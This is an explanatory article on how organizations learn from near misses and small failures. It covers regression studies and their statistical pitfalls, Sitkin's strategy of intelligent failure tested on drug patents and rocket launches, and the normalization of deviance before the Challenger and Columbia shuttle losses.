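# Organizational learning from small failures and near misses

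## Near misses, small failures and how learning from them is measured

Organizational learning is a lasting change in an organization's routines or knowledge that comes from experience and alters later results. An airline that rewrites its de-icing procedure after a bad takeoff has learned in this sense if crews follow the new procedure and have less trouble with ice. Scholars of management, psychology and safety have looked for such learning in airlines, railways, hospitals and factories, and companies that build AI systems now face the same problem of how to learn from experience. All these organizations most want to prevent disasters, but most of the experience they can learn from is of much milder events.

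A delivery van with worn brakes can illustrate the main terms. One morning the van rolls too far in the depot and dents its bumper on a post. This is a small failure, an outcome that falls short of what the firm intended but has consequences it can easily bear. A week later the van slides through a red light into an empty crossing. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance (nobody happened to be crossing). The following week the van slides through the same light and kills a cyclist. This is a serious failure, because the firm can't repair the harm. The dent and the near miss were both precursors of the death, meaning earlier, milder events that share a cause with a later serious one. A flat tyre would also have been a small failure, but not a precursor, because it was unrelated to the brakes.

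An event is a precursor only because of its cause, so somebody has to work out the cause. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes an accident in June 1997 at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas, where a drive shaft blew out of a check valve and the escaping gas exploded. The same type of valve had failed in a similar way several times before, at Deer Park and at other Shell sites, but Shell had not adequately identified or shared the lessons. In Cooke's view, people see the precursors only in hindsight unless they have a working system for collecting and comparing such events.

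Definitions of a near miss vary, which affects what researchers count. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin count only events that had a real chance of ending in disaster and avoided it by luck (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Aviation authorities define the term more broadly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, as quoted by Georgetown University, includes any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". This covers events in which a crew's skill prevented an accident, and events that never came close to harming anyone.

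The review *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) separates the quality of a process from the quality of its outcome. In its terms, the van at the empty crossing is a spurious success, because the process went wrong but the outcome was fine. A patient's death after faultless surgery is a spurious failure. Spurious successes are extremely common. One analysis of airline crews cited in the review found an error in the cockpit at least every four minutes, but very few of these errors led to incidents or accidents. People who judge their methods by results alone will get reassuring feedback nearly all the time, whether or not the methods are sound.

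### Why safe organizations run short of accidents

Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) argues that as commercial aviation gets better at preventing accidents, it has less to learn from if it studies only accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of US airlines from 1983 to 1997, reports about one fatal accident per three million flights. At that rate, an airline making 300,000 flights a year would average one fatal accident every ten years, and much of its staff and some of its fleet would change between accidents. Lesser events were far more common. Between 1986 and 1996, the nine largest airlines averaged 3.1 accidents of any severity and 18 serious incidents a year. The shortage of fatal accidents also limits research. Haunschild and Sullivan pooled fatal and non-fatal accidents partly because there were too few fatal ones to model.

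Whether near misses and small failures can stand in for accidents that have not happened depends on whether they have the same causes. The common-cause hypothesis claims that they do, but that claim needs its own evidence. An organization can also seek out small failures deliberately. The management scholar Sim Sitkin used the term "intelligent failures" for planned, modest failures that yield usable information under uncertainty. In either case, the organization still has to learn from the events.

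### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues sort the findings of their review under three conditions for learning from failure.

Opportunity means having information about what went wrong and the time to think about it. The information can come from an organization's own failures, its near misses or other organizations. In practice, opportunity depends on things like whether anyone records a near miss and whether the staff who were there have an hour free to discuss it. More difficult work can supply more information. In a 2013 study of British fertility clinics by Stan and Vermeulen, which the review describes, private clinics could pick patients with good prospects, while public clinics had to take everyone. The public clinics therefore failed more at first, but then improved faster. Near failures may even provide more information than failures, as Kim and Miner found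 in a 2007 study of banks. A failed bank disappears and is forgotten, while people at a bank that nearly failed can still explain how it recovered.

Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to acting on that information. Blame is the usual obstacle. Nurses or mechanics who expect management to blame whoever was nearest have good reason to keep quiet, and they are often right. The sociologist Charles Perrow reported that investigators had attributed 70% to 80% of industrial accidents to operators, while a re-examination put the share at 30% to 40%. Motivation also fades. After a drug recall, pharmaceutical companies worked to prevent another until their attention returned to profits and other goals. A European telecoms company that the review discusses had 14 strategic failures to study and learned from none of them. Its managers blamed the failures on outside causes and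 expected that admitting them would hurt their careers.

Ability is the skill of tracing an event to its cause and then finding a change that works. Israeli fighter crews built this skill in debriefings after every mission, where they watched camera footage while discussing what they thought had happened, and discovered how unreliable their impressions were. The evidence for whole organizations is thinner because hardly anyone measures ability directly. In one study of 16 clinics adopting a new kind of heart surgery, some improved much faster than others that had done the same number of operations. The reviewers attributed the difference to ability more or less by elimination, but it remains unexplained and could reflect much besides skill.

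Dahlin and colleagues conclude that learning is likely only when all three conditions are sufficiently met, and that deliberate learning can't happen without motivation. This seems plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. Most of the studies they reviewed examined only one or two of the conditions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how the three work together.

### The learning regression

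Case studies can show a firm changing a procedure. To find out whether accidents then fell, and by more than they would have anyway, researchers usually turn to archives and a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity moves with several others at once. The approach descends from the learning curve in manufacturing, where the cost of making an aeroplane or a ship falls steadily as a yard builds more of them. For safety, a typical version is:

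ln(accident rate) = a + b₁ × ln(operating experience) + b₂ × (own past accidents) + b₃ × (own past near misses) + b₄ × (other organizations' past accidents) + controls

In this equation, ln is the natural logarithm, and the controls include variables such as size, age and profitability. Each b is a coefficient estimated from the data, which typically have one row for each organization in each year. Researchers interpret a negative coefficient as learning, because it means that having more past events of that kind is associated with fewer accidents later. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, fitted a model of this type to data on US airlines. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, related the accident costs of American freight railroads to their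 own and other railroads' operating and accident experience.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that an airline will have 4 accidents per 100,000 departures when its recent past is quiet. Now suppose the airline has doubled its operating experience and had two accidents and five near misses, while its competitors have had ten accidents.

| Predictor | Invented coefficient | Invented change | Effect on log rate |
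|---|---|---|---|
| Operating experience (log) | −0.20 | doubled | −0.14 |
| Own accidents | −0.10 | 2 more | −0.20 |
| Own near misses | −0.02 | 5 more | −0.10 |
| Others' accidents | −0.01 | 10 more | −0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.54 |

Because the model works in logarithms, a total of −0.54 multiplies the predicted rate by e^−0.54, or about 0.58, which lowers it from 4 to about 2.3. If the near-miss coefficient had been +0.02, the rate would have fallen only to about 2.8, and a researcher might conclude that the airline was taking its near misses as reassurance.

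Near misses are a source of lessons, but they are also a symptom of danger. Sloppy maintenance, for example, produces near misses this year and accidents next year. In a regression of accidents on earlier near misses, the underlying danger raises the coefficient and learning lowers it, so the estimate shows only their combined effect. Researchers partly address this with fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own average and so remove any lasting difference between careful and careless airlines. Fixed effects don't remove changes within an airline, such as a decline in maintenance that began two years ago.

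### Where the regression goes wrong

Researchers have to rely on reports to count near misses, so a change in the count may only reflect a change in reporting. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, introduced a computerized surveillance system, and the number of reported incidents rose substantially. Because their data begin in 1983, Haunschild and Sullivan also analysed accidents separately, since an airline can hardly conceal an accident. Suppose an airline used to report 20 of every 100 near misses and a new safety director gets it to report 60. Its near-miss count triples even if the actual number stays the same. If the director also improves maintenance, accidents fall as the count rises, and a regression of accidents on reported near misses would give a negative coefficient. That would suggest the airline had learned from the reports, even if nobody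 had read them. A low count can be just as misleading. Cooke discusses a study of 36 oil refineries in which some of the simpler plants reported no spills and supplied no injury figures, and points out that a refinery with a poor system for learning from incidents would tend to report fewer of them, however many occurred.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one. If a hundred airlines each expect three accidents a year, a few will have seven through bad luck alone. Those few will average about three the following year, and the drop looks like learning. Fixed effects do not help much, because a year above an airline's own average must be balanced by years below it in the same record. Haunschild and Sullivan considered the problem when they tested whether past accidents of one type reduced later accidents of that type. They found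 a reduction only for accidents with a single cause, and argued that regression to the mean would not be limited to those accidents. The argument is fair for that test, but it does not cover the broader finding that airlines with more past events had lower rates afterwards.

The most damaging criticism concerns how researchers count experience. Bennett and Snyder (2017) noted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that fieldwork suggests organizations rarely learn from failure, whereas statistical studies keep finding that they do. Many of those studies predict the next outcome from two running totals, one of past successes and one of past failures. Bennett and Snyder tried this method on random data that contained no learning. They generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, and ran the standard regression. Past failures appeared to make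 the next failure less likely, and the result was statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise on 1,000 new sets of random data, the coefficients were statistically significant about half the time, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test.

The cause is partly mechanical. If the sequence of attempts is split into stretches, with a new one starting after each failure, the number of past failures is constant within each stretch. Every completed stretch is then a run of successes ending in one failure. The failure always falls where the count of past successes is highest, so past successes appear to raise the chance of failure, whatever process produced the data. But the true chance of failure never changes, and both totals grow over time, so the coefficient on past failures has to turn negative to cancel the false effect of the successes. Researchers have been reading that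 negative coefficient as learning. A second problem is that random fluctuations stay in a running total permanently and accumulate without limit (econometricians call this a unit root), so the ordinary thresholds for significance no longer apply.

Bennett and Snyder propose, as a remedy, counting only failures, or only successes, over a short sliding window such as the last five attempts. On random data, this method correctly gave an average effect of zero. When they built real learning into the simulation, with each recent failure cutting the chance of another by one percentage point, the method recovered that figure.

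They then turned to liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. The standard regression, run on the 99 centres that opened in 1989 or later, appeared to show strong learning. But when they assigned the deaths at random, the coefficient was about twice as large, so chance alone produced more apparent learning than the real records showed. Using their own method on more than 111,000 transplants, they found that the risk of death was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points higher in the operation immediately after a death, on a base of a little over 1%. Deaths further back generally made no difference.

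This is weaker evidence against learning than it may seem. The average gap between transplants at a centre was under nine days, so even the ten previous operations that Bennett and Snyder examined span about three months. If a hospital spent half a year investigating a death and then changed its procedures, the analysis would probably miss any resulting improvement. The records also identify centres but not surgeons. Bennett and Snyder say that their results neither rule out learning from failure nor necessarily refute the earlier studies, whose controls may reduce the problem.

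Dahlin and colleagues replied that most studies in the field already use moving windows and give older events less weight, and they suspected that the warning was overstated. They accepted a deeper concern, that researchers assume without testing that successes and failures teach in the same way and that their effects simply add up. *Strategy Science*, the journal that had published the critique, gave it a best paper award in 2026. The awards committee sided more firmly with Bennett and Snyder in comments posted on an Academy of Management forum (*Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). It said the flawed method was widely used and judged that, without the remedy, the qualitative studies are more informative.

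The criticism matters more for some studies than for others. It applies fully to research on satellite launches that enters lifetime totals of successes and failures together. It applies less to Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study, which Bennett and Snyder also list as an example, because that study counts events over three years and discounts the older ones. However, the study still includes the airline's age, which rises steadily like a running total. Researchers can easily check any study of this kind by shuffling the accidents at random, rerunning the same regression and seeing how much apparent learning it produces.

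## Sitkin's strategy of small losses, tested in drug research and rocket launches

Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, argued that organizations should seek out some failures, provided that each one is small. He called this a strategy of small losses. Later studies of drug patents and rocket launches by other researchers only partly support the idea.

### The trouble with a run of successes

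Sitkin accepted that a run of successes gives staff confidence and gives managers evidence that the current routines work. He also accepted that it lets everyone concentrate on repeating those routines well, which makes results steadier. The trouble comes when conditions change, because by then people have stopped checking work that always goes well and stopped looking for other ways to do it. The firm also loses variety as it puts more money each year into whatever has been working, closes unusual projects, and cuts the jobs of people who knew how to do something else.

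Research on companies gives this some support. NYU Stern's *Success and failure in cognitive learning*, a page of teaching notes, cites work by Miller that linked long periods of success to inertia, inattention and insularity. It also cites a finding by Miller and Chen that firms took fewer types of competitive action after high-revenue periods and more types after low-revenue periods. Complacency could explain this, but a firm whose products are selling well may also have good reason not to change them.

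A failure interrupts the pattern because it contradicts what people expected. If a firm's sales forecast comes true, its managers may understand their customers or may just have been lucky, and they have little reason to find out which. If the forecast fails, they know at least one of the assumptions behind it was wrong. In *Are you squandering your intelligent failures?*, the management scholar Rita McGrath (2023) describes failure as about the only way an organization can meaningfully reset its expectations.

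Sitkin claimed that failures should be modest, big enough to puzzle people but too small for anyone to need a defence. After a large failure, managers have careers and budgets to protect, so they try to explain it away or blame somebody, and they tend to retreat to the methods they know best. A trivial failure goes unnoticed. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since he gave no way of saying in advance where the range between trivial and large begins and ends.

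It may also be narrower than he hoped. Edmondson (2011), in *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. These are guesses made in conversation, but if they are even roughly right, most small failures already make people defensive. Cannon and Edmondson (2005), in *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, report that Bank of America turned some real branches into laboratories for new ideas and set a target failure rate of 30%, a rate meant to show that staff were really experimenting. Because the bank still rewarded them mainly for routine performance, employees remained reluctant to experiment until management changed the rewards.

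### Five criteria for an intelligent failure

Sitkin reserved the term "intelligent failure" for failures that meet five criteria. The table below lists the criteria, the reason for each, and how each applies to two cases that Edmondson describes.

| Criterion | Reason | IDEO's pilot project | A telecoms company's broadband launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful planning | People can tell why it went wrong | Met | Not met |
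| Genuinely uncertain outcome | The result tells people something new | Met | Met |
| Modest scale | A bad result is not a catastrophe | Met | Not met |
| Quick response | Little time passes before people interpret the result | Met, as far as one can tell | Possible |
| Familiar enough territory | The lesson carries over to other work | Met | Met |

The design firm IDEO was very good at designing products within its clients' existing lines. It wanted to start helping clients choose entirely new lines, but knew it had not yet worked out how. So it took on one small project with a mattress company, without announcing a new business. The project failed, in that the client kept its old product strategy. IDEO then hired people with business degrees and put some of the client's managers on the project team. By 2011, according to Edmondson, this kind of work brought in more than a third of IDEO's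 revenue. She gives no dates for the changes, so the speed of the response is the criterion most open to doubt. The story was also picked because it ended well, and plenty of other firms must have run small pilots, failed, changed something and still not succeeded.

The telecoms company, which Edmondson disguises under a pseudonym, was preparing to sell DSL, an early form of broadband over telephone lines. It ran a small pilot, staffed with expert service representatives and offered to customers who were comfortable with technology. The pilot went well, but after launching the service in full, the company missed 75% of its commitments to customers. The outcome was uncertain enough, and the company was familiar with selling services over telephone lines. Missed commitments show up quickly, so managers could have responded in time. But a full launch isn't modest in scale, and the planning was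 poor because the pilot didn't test how ordinary staff would serve ordinary customers.

The pilot is the more instructive half of this case. It was small and cheap, and it would have been a useful failure if the company had allowed it to fail. McGrath adds two criteria that address this problem. People should write down their assumptions beforehand and test them at checkpoints fixed in advance. If the company had written down "our average representative can set this up for our average customer", somebody would probably have noticed that the pilot was not testing this assumption.

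### Lapsed patents as small failures

Drug companies have good reason to want their failures early and cheap. Chicago Booth's *Why new drugs are worth pursuing even when they fail* puts the average cost of creating a new drug at $1.4 billion, and more than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. Some companies have also learned from their failures. Cannon and Edmondson describe the case of Alimta, an experimental chemotherapy drug from Eli Lilly that had apparently failed its trial. A mathematician at the company, whose job was to investigate failures, discovered that the patients who reacted badly tended to be short of folic acid. Doctors could solve the problem by giving folic acid along with the drug.

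A failed trial in cancer patients is not a small failure, but Khanna, Guler and Nerkar (2016) found a large sample of small ones in patents. Their paper, *Fail Often, Fail Big, and Fail Fast?*, counts a small failure each time a drug company lets a US patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee. Drug companies usually patent a possible treatment early, often years before they know whether it will become a medicine. The renewal fee is due every four years, and UNC Kenan-Flagler's *A prescription for innovation* puts it at around $15,000. That is trivial for a company that may earn billions from a successful drug, so a company that declines to pay has presumably decided that the idea is worth very little.

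They followed 97 pharmaceutical firms from 1980 to 2002. The data included 156,267 patents, of which the firms had given up about 56,000 (36%) by 2002. For each firm, the researchers recorded how many patents lapsed, how early in its life each one lapsed, and how important it was, measured by the number of later patents that cited it. They then measured the quantity of the firm's later research by its number of new patents, and the quality by the citations those patents received.

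Firms that had let more patents lapse, a form of small failure, went on to file fewer patents, but other inventors cited the new ones more often, a sign of higher quality. The gain in quality was greater when the lapsed patents had themselves attracted more citations, and when the firm gave them up early, say at four years rather than twelve. The fall in quantity was "a big surprise" to Nerkar.

To find out why this happened, the researchers interviewed patent attorneys at drug companies and four scientists who had worked at firms in the sample. At large firms, scientists report their discoveries to an intellectual property office, and the attorneys there decide which ones to patent and which old patents to keep. The scientists said that losing one patent was common and meant little, but that after losing several they might change the direction of their research. So scientists did learn from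 the losses, but slowly, because the office was often far away and because scientists value their independence and may not welcome corporate feedback.

These results appear to support Sitkin's strategy. Tens of thousands of cheap failures were associated with better research, and the early ones helped most, which fits his criterion of a quick response, though four years is quick only by the drug industry's standards. The greater benefit from important patents fits less well with a simple rule that smaller failures are better.

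The interviews also suggest another explanation. The same office decides which old patents to drop and which new discoveries to file. If a company appoints a stricter head of intellectual property, more old patents will lapse and the company will file fewer new ones. Those it does file will be the most promising, so they'll collect more citations on average. This pattern matches the data, and it could occur even if the scientists had learned nothing. If the office became stricter because so many earlier patents had proved worthless, that would still be a kind of learning, but the attorneys would have learned to choose among discoveries, not the scientists to make better ones. Comparing laboratories within the same company could help distinguish the two explanations. If laboratories that had lost patents then improved more than those that hadn't, a change at head office could not easily explain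 the difference.

### Failed launches

Rocket launches allow a different kind of test, because a failed launch is usually expensive and public. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied almost every orbital launch attempt from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the sample as 4,663 launches by 36 organizations in nine countries, with 443 failures. *Making the Most of Failure*, published by strategy+business, gives 426. By either count, a little under one launch in ten failed.

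Madsen and Desai tried to predict whether a given launch would fail. Their main predictors were the past successes and failures of the launching organization and of other organizations. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each predictor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. More past failures went with a lower chance of another failure. Past successes had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and this held for other organizations' launches as well as an organization's own.

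Madsen and Desai measured each organization's improvement against its own earlier performance. They explicitly warned against concluding that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later than organizations with none, which is how strategy+business summarized the result. For example, a launch company that succeeds 70% of the time might climb to 75% after a failure, while one that succeeds 95% of the time stays at 95% after another success. The weaker company has learned more, but the stronger one is still the better choice for launching a satellite. The researchers also didn't rule out learning from success, but they concluded that it is far from automatic, since launch organizations have every incentive to do it and apparently did not.

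They also estimated how fast knowledge from failures and from successes wears off. They added a depreciation parameter, which gives older launches less weight than recent ones, and looked for the value that best fitted the record. According to strategy+business, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held steady, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89), compared with about 4% from a success.

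The figure for failures is more meaningful than the 34% for successes. Successes had no detectable effect on later launches, so it is hard to say what the 34% is a share of. It makes sense that lessons from failures are lost more slowly. After a successful launch there may be nothing to write down, but a failed one leads to an investigation report, redesigned parts and new checklist entries that remain in use after the engineers have moved on.

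Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned more from large failures than from small ones, which is the most awkward finding for Sitkin. *strategy+business* adds that organizations did a poor job of finding anything new in small failures and near misses. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, cite studies of airlines, mining and launches for the view that more severe failures give organizations a stronger push to learn. Madsen and Desai used the running totals that Bennett and Snyder criticized, which makes the overall effect of failure doubtful, but that flaw doesn't obviously explain why organizations would seem to learn more from large failures than from small ones.

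According to Bennett and Snyder, a 2013 study of heart surgeons by KC, Staats and Gino suggested that people may learn more from their own successes than from their own failures. The study used the same kind of running totals, so it is open to the same doubts. A surgeon who loses a patient may find the death painful to examine, and has no board of inquiry or engineering department to examine it for them. Whether failure teaches more than success could therefore depend on having an organization that investigates the failure.

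### What remains of the case for small failures

Neither study tests Sitkin's idea directly. A lapsed patent is a small loss, but it may reflect only a change of budget. The loss of a rocket is usually large and unplanned, so most of the failures in the launch data were not intelligent failures. A direct test would compare organizations that planned small failures according to the five criteria with similar organizations that did not.

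Still, the launch result is a serious objection to one step in Sitkin's argument. He expected modest failures to attract attention, and in the launch industry they seem not to have attracted enough. Large failures may have taught more because they contain more information, since a rocket that explodes can reveal several faults at once. They may also have taught more because they get more investigation. A government appoints a commission when an astronaut dies, while one odd sensor reading gets an hour of one person's time. Cannon and Edmondson lean towards this second explanation, observing that organizations investigate catastrophes at length but chronically neglect the everyday failures that could have warned of them. If they are right, an organization could learn more from its small failures by studying them harder. Madsen and Desai's data can't separate the two explanations, because larger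 failures also get more investigation.

A large failure may teach more than a small one, but it also costs more. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a rocket costs a company $100 million and leads to changes that cut its risk of losing another by 10%, while a valve that fails on a test stand costs $200,000 and leads to changes that cut the same risk by 0.5%. About 21 valve failures would reduce the risk as much as one lost rocket (0.995 multiplied by itself 21 times is about 0.9), and they would cost $4.2 million. If the engineers investigated only one valve failure in ten, the company would need 210 of them, at a cost of $42 million, which is still less than half the cost of losing the rocket.

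The comparison holds only if the small failures are precursors of the large one, and valve tests won't reveal a fault in the guidance software. It also depends on engineers learning as much from the twentieth valve failure as from the first, which is an optimistic assumption. But small failures are reliably frequent, since a test stand can produce several a month.

The data on launches after a failure also come only from organizations that were able to continue. An organization that goes bankrupt after losing a rocket, or whose government cancels the programme, makes no further launches. This probably makes large failures look more useful than they are to an organization deciding how much risk to take. And when a failure kills people on board, no later improvement makes up for their deaths.

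In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advised against seeking out failure and urged organizations to analyse their small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones. Madsen likewise suggested drawing lessons from smaller, cheaper mistakes, as Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts*. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from Madsen and Desai's regression, which found that launch organizations had mostly failed to learn from small failures.

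A later study complicates Sitkin's criterion of a quick response. In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) used launches from 1957 to 2017 to test whether organizations learn more when they repeat an activity quickly or leave longer gaps. Faster was generally better, but a slower pace helped when the activity was new or complex, or when the organization had recently failed. Intelligent failures happen under these same conditions. The two ideas are compatible if a quick response means starting to interpret a result straight away rather than rushing into the next attempt. A team that launches again within weeks, before it understands what went wrong, might seem to meet Sitkin's criterion but would probably learn less.

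### Where planned failure does not belong

Edmondson accepts Sitkin's idea but limits where it applies. She sorts failures into three kinds according to the work that produced them. Preventable failures happen in routine operations, when somebody departs from the known right way to do the job through inattention, lack of skill or deliberate choice. Complex failures happen in places like emergency rooms and nuclear power plants, where people, equipment and problems can combine in ways nobody has met before. Intelligent failures happen in work where nobody could have known the answer beforehand, such as discovering a drug or testing an unfamiliar market.

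Producing failures on purpose makes sense only when people are trying something new. IDEO's slogan was "Fail often in order to succeed sooner", and Edmondson remarks that it "would hardly promote success in a manufacturing plant". A worker who fits a car's brakes wrongly to see what happens will learn nothing that isn't already in the manual. In complex systems, small failures are inevitable, and the task is to find and correct them before several combine to cause an accident.

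People can also learn from failures in routine work. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who spots an actual or possible problem can pull a cord to call for help. If the team can't fix it within a minute, production stops until they understand it. Toyota doesn't want or plan these failures, but it treats each one as worth stopping the line for. This is close to what Desai recommends for near misses. It also avoids the main weakness in Sitkin's argument, because the rule makes people pay attention to failures they might otherwise ignore as too small.

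Most organizations do more than one of these kinds of work, sometimes with the same equipment. A launch company testing a new engine on an empty stand is doing new work and should expect some of its engines to break. When the same company installs that engine on its fiftieth rocket, it is doing routine work within a complex system. If a bolt comes loose there, the company learns very little that it could not have learned by checking the bolt with a torque wrench.

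## Space shuttle damage and the experiments on near misses read as success

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls the space shuttle an experimental vehicle, one on which engineers expected many small things to go wrong in every mission. NASA ran the shuttle as if its flights were routine. Managers had a schedule to keep and little money or time for research between launches.

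On earlier shuttle flights, NASA had seen joints erode in the booster rockets and insulating foam strike the shuttle, and each time the shuttle had returned. Each of these small problems eventually destroyed a shuttle. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven aboard, because a piece of foam had hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch.

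### How the damage became acceptable

The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, or foam to break off the external tank. The foam kept ice from forming on the tank, which held super-cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen. The specification allowed no significant debris to come off the tank, and it required the heat-shield tiles on the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, to withstand only tiny impacts. Even a thumbnail pressed lightly into parts of the heat shield left a mark. After the first flight in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

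According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the turning point in both histories was the first decision to accept the damage. Engineers analysed the first incident, concluded that the design could tolerate it, and either applied a temporary fix or accepted the risk. After that, they expected more eroded rings and foam strikes. When the damage got worse, they widened the range they considered normal, which the board compares to "an elastic waistband". The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions before Challenger, called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules because it has not yet caused harm.

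The clearest warning about the O-rings came in January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights. When it returned, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, blackening the putty in between. The joint had nearly failed. The engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work got little priority because the erosion of the first ring was within their experience, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida. NASA had once put the joint in the most serious category of its list of critical parts, but later moved it to a milder category for parts with a backup. A month before Challenger's last launch, it closed the problem in its reporting system. When cold weather returned the day before that launch, the engineers still had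 no test data.

Some of the largest pieces of foam shed by the shuttle's tank came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. NASA first noticed a loss there in 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece came off. It opened a formal anomaly, which meant that somebody had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA closed the anomaly after the orbiter's managers reported that they had repaired the tiles, although the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. In 1992 another loss coincided with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed that case as an "accepted flight risk", and another closed it on the grounds that it wasn't a safety issue.

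NASA could call a problem an accepted risk if people understood the threat and considered the circumstances unlikely to recur. Foam loss fit this definition poorly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and nobody had properly established why the foam came off. After Challenger, NASA had also introduced the term "in-family" for problems within its previous experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. The reform was sensible, but it also meant that a danger got less attention the more often it appeared.

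In October 2002, a chunk of bipod foam about a foot long hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's boosters and left a gouge three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended opening an anomaly. Managers had done so for every earlier bipod loss they knew of, but this time they only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and propose a correction. The engineers' deadline was after the next launch, and managers later postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's last. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* recounts that Columbia's crew learned of the foam strike on their shuttle while in orbit but were told not to worry because NASA had seen similar damage many times.

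Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill, but people at NASA did not see their decisions that way. They examined incidents one at a time, often with several trouble-free flights in between. They also grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, when they found faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure could plainly end a mission. Foam strikes, by contrast, seemed only to damage some tiles and lengthen the turnaround.

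The board also blames shrinking budgets, pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time, and a weak safety organization. Any of these could have kept the shuttles flying even if the safe landings had reassured nobody, so we can't tell from the two histories how much the near misses themselves contributed. To find out, researchers needed to compare people who had heard about a near miss with otherwise similar people who hadn't.

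### The lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) made this comparison in two stages in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They suspected that people count a near miss as a success, and so feel safer after it, even when they know chance played a part.

In the first study, participants, who included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager in charge of a space mission. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to success, others to a near miss, and others to failure. Both the students and the NASA group rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed significantly lower.

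The participation of NASA staff matters because students might not know what a close call in space looks like. Similar ratings don't prove that people saw no difference, since a small sample can hide a modest gap. But the same participants clearly marked the manager down for failure, so they could use the scale to criticise. If only chance separated the near miss from the failure, they were giving managers credit or blame for luck.

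The researchers wrote that when managers are not held accountable for near misses, both the manager and the organization lose an opportunity to learn. Holding managers accountable, however, raises the problem of blame that Dahlin and colleagues described. An organization could partly avoid this problem by reviewing the decisions behind a near miss without lowering the evaluation of anyone who reported it. The experiment did not test this approach, and its participants received the full story, whereas in practice the manager is often one of the few people who know how close the mission came to failing.

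### The rover

In the second set of studies, participants made decisions themselves instead of judging someone else's. They operated a simulated planetary rover day by day. A later drive could damage the rover's wheels, and the screens showed estimates of that damage and data on failures. Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material shows that everyone saw the failure data, but only one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. The student version set out payoffs, so participants' decisions had some consequence for them.

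People who had read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often and perceived less risk. The researchers concluded that these people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering the statistical probability they assigned to failure. They had checked whether participants revised that probability downwards, including whether they might be updating it as probability theory recommends.

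The risk people feel can differ from the risk they state. Someone who has cycled to work without a helmet for ten years may quote the accident figures correctly, yet still feel that a helmet is unnecessary and act on that feeling. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that felt risk comes from associations built up by experience, while stated probability comes from applying rules. A gap between two answers on a questionnaire can't by itself show that different mental processes produced them.

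Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, describe the same experiments as evidence that people with near-miss experience underestimated the probability of failure. The original abstract is more careful, and the difference matters in practice. A safety officer can correct distorted estimates by circulating better statistics, but this will probably achieve very little if people already accept the statistics and feel safe anyway.

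A later study, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), supports the second reading. In hurricane scenarios, people who learned that a house had escaped flood damage in an earlier storm were less likely to buy flood insurance, and people were less willing to evacuate a house that past hurricanes had left undamaged. The effect also appeared among people with a particular interest in risk. In a passage that Sundali and colleagues quote, the researchers wrote that participants "simply felt differently about the initial probabilities that were given" rather than updating them or calculating new ones.

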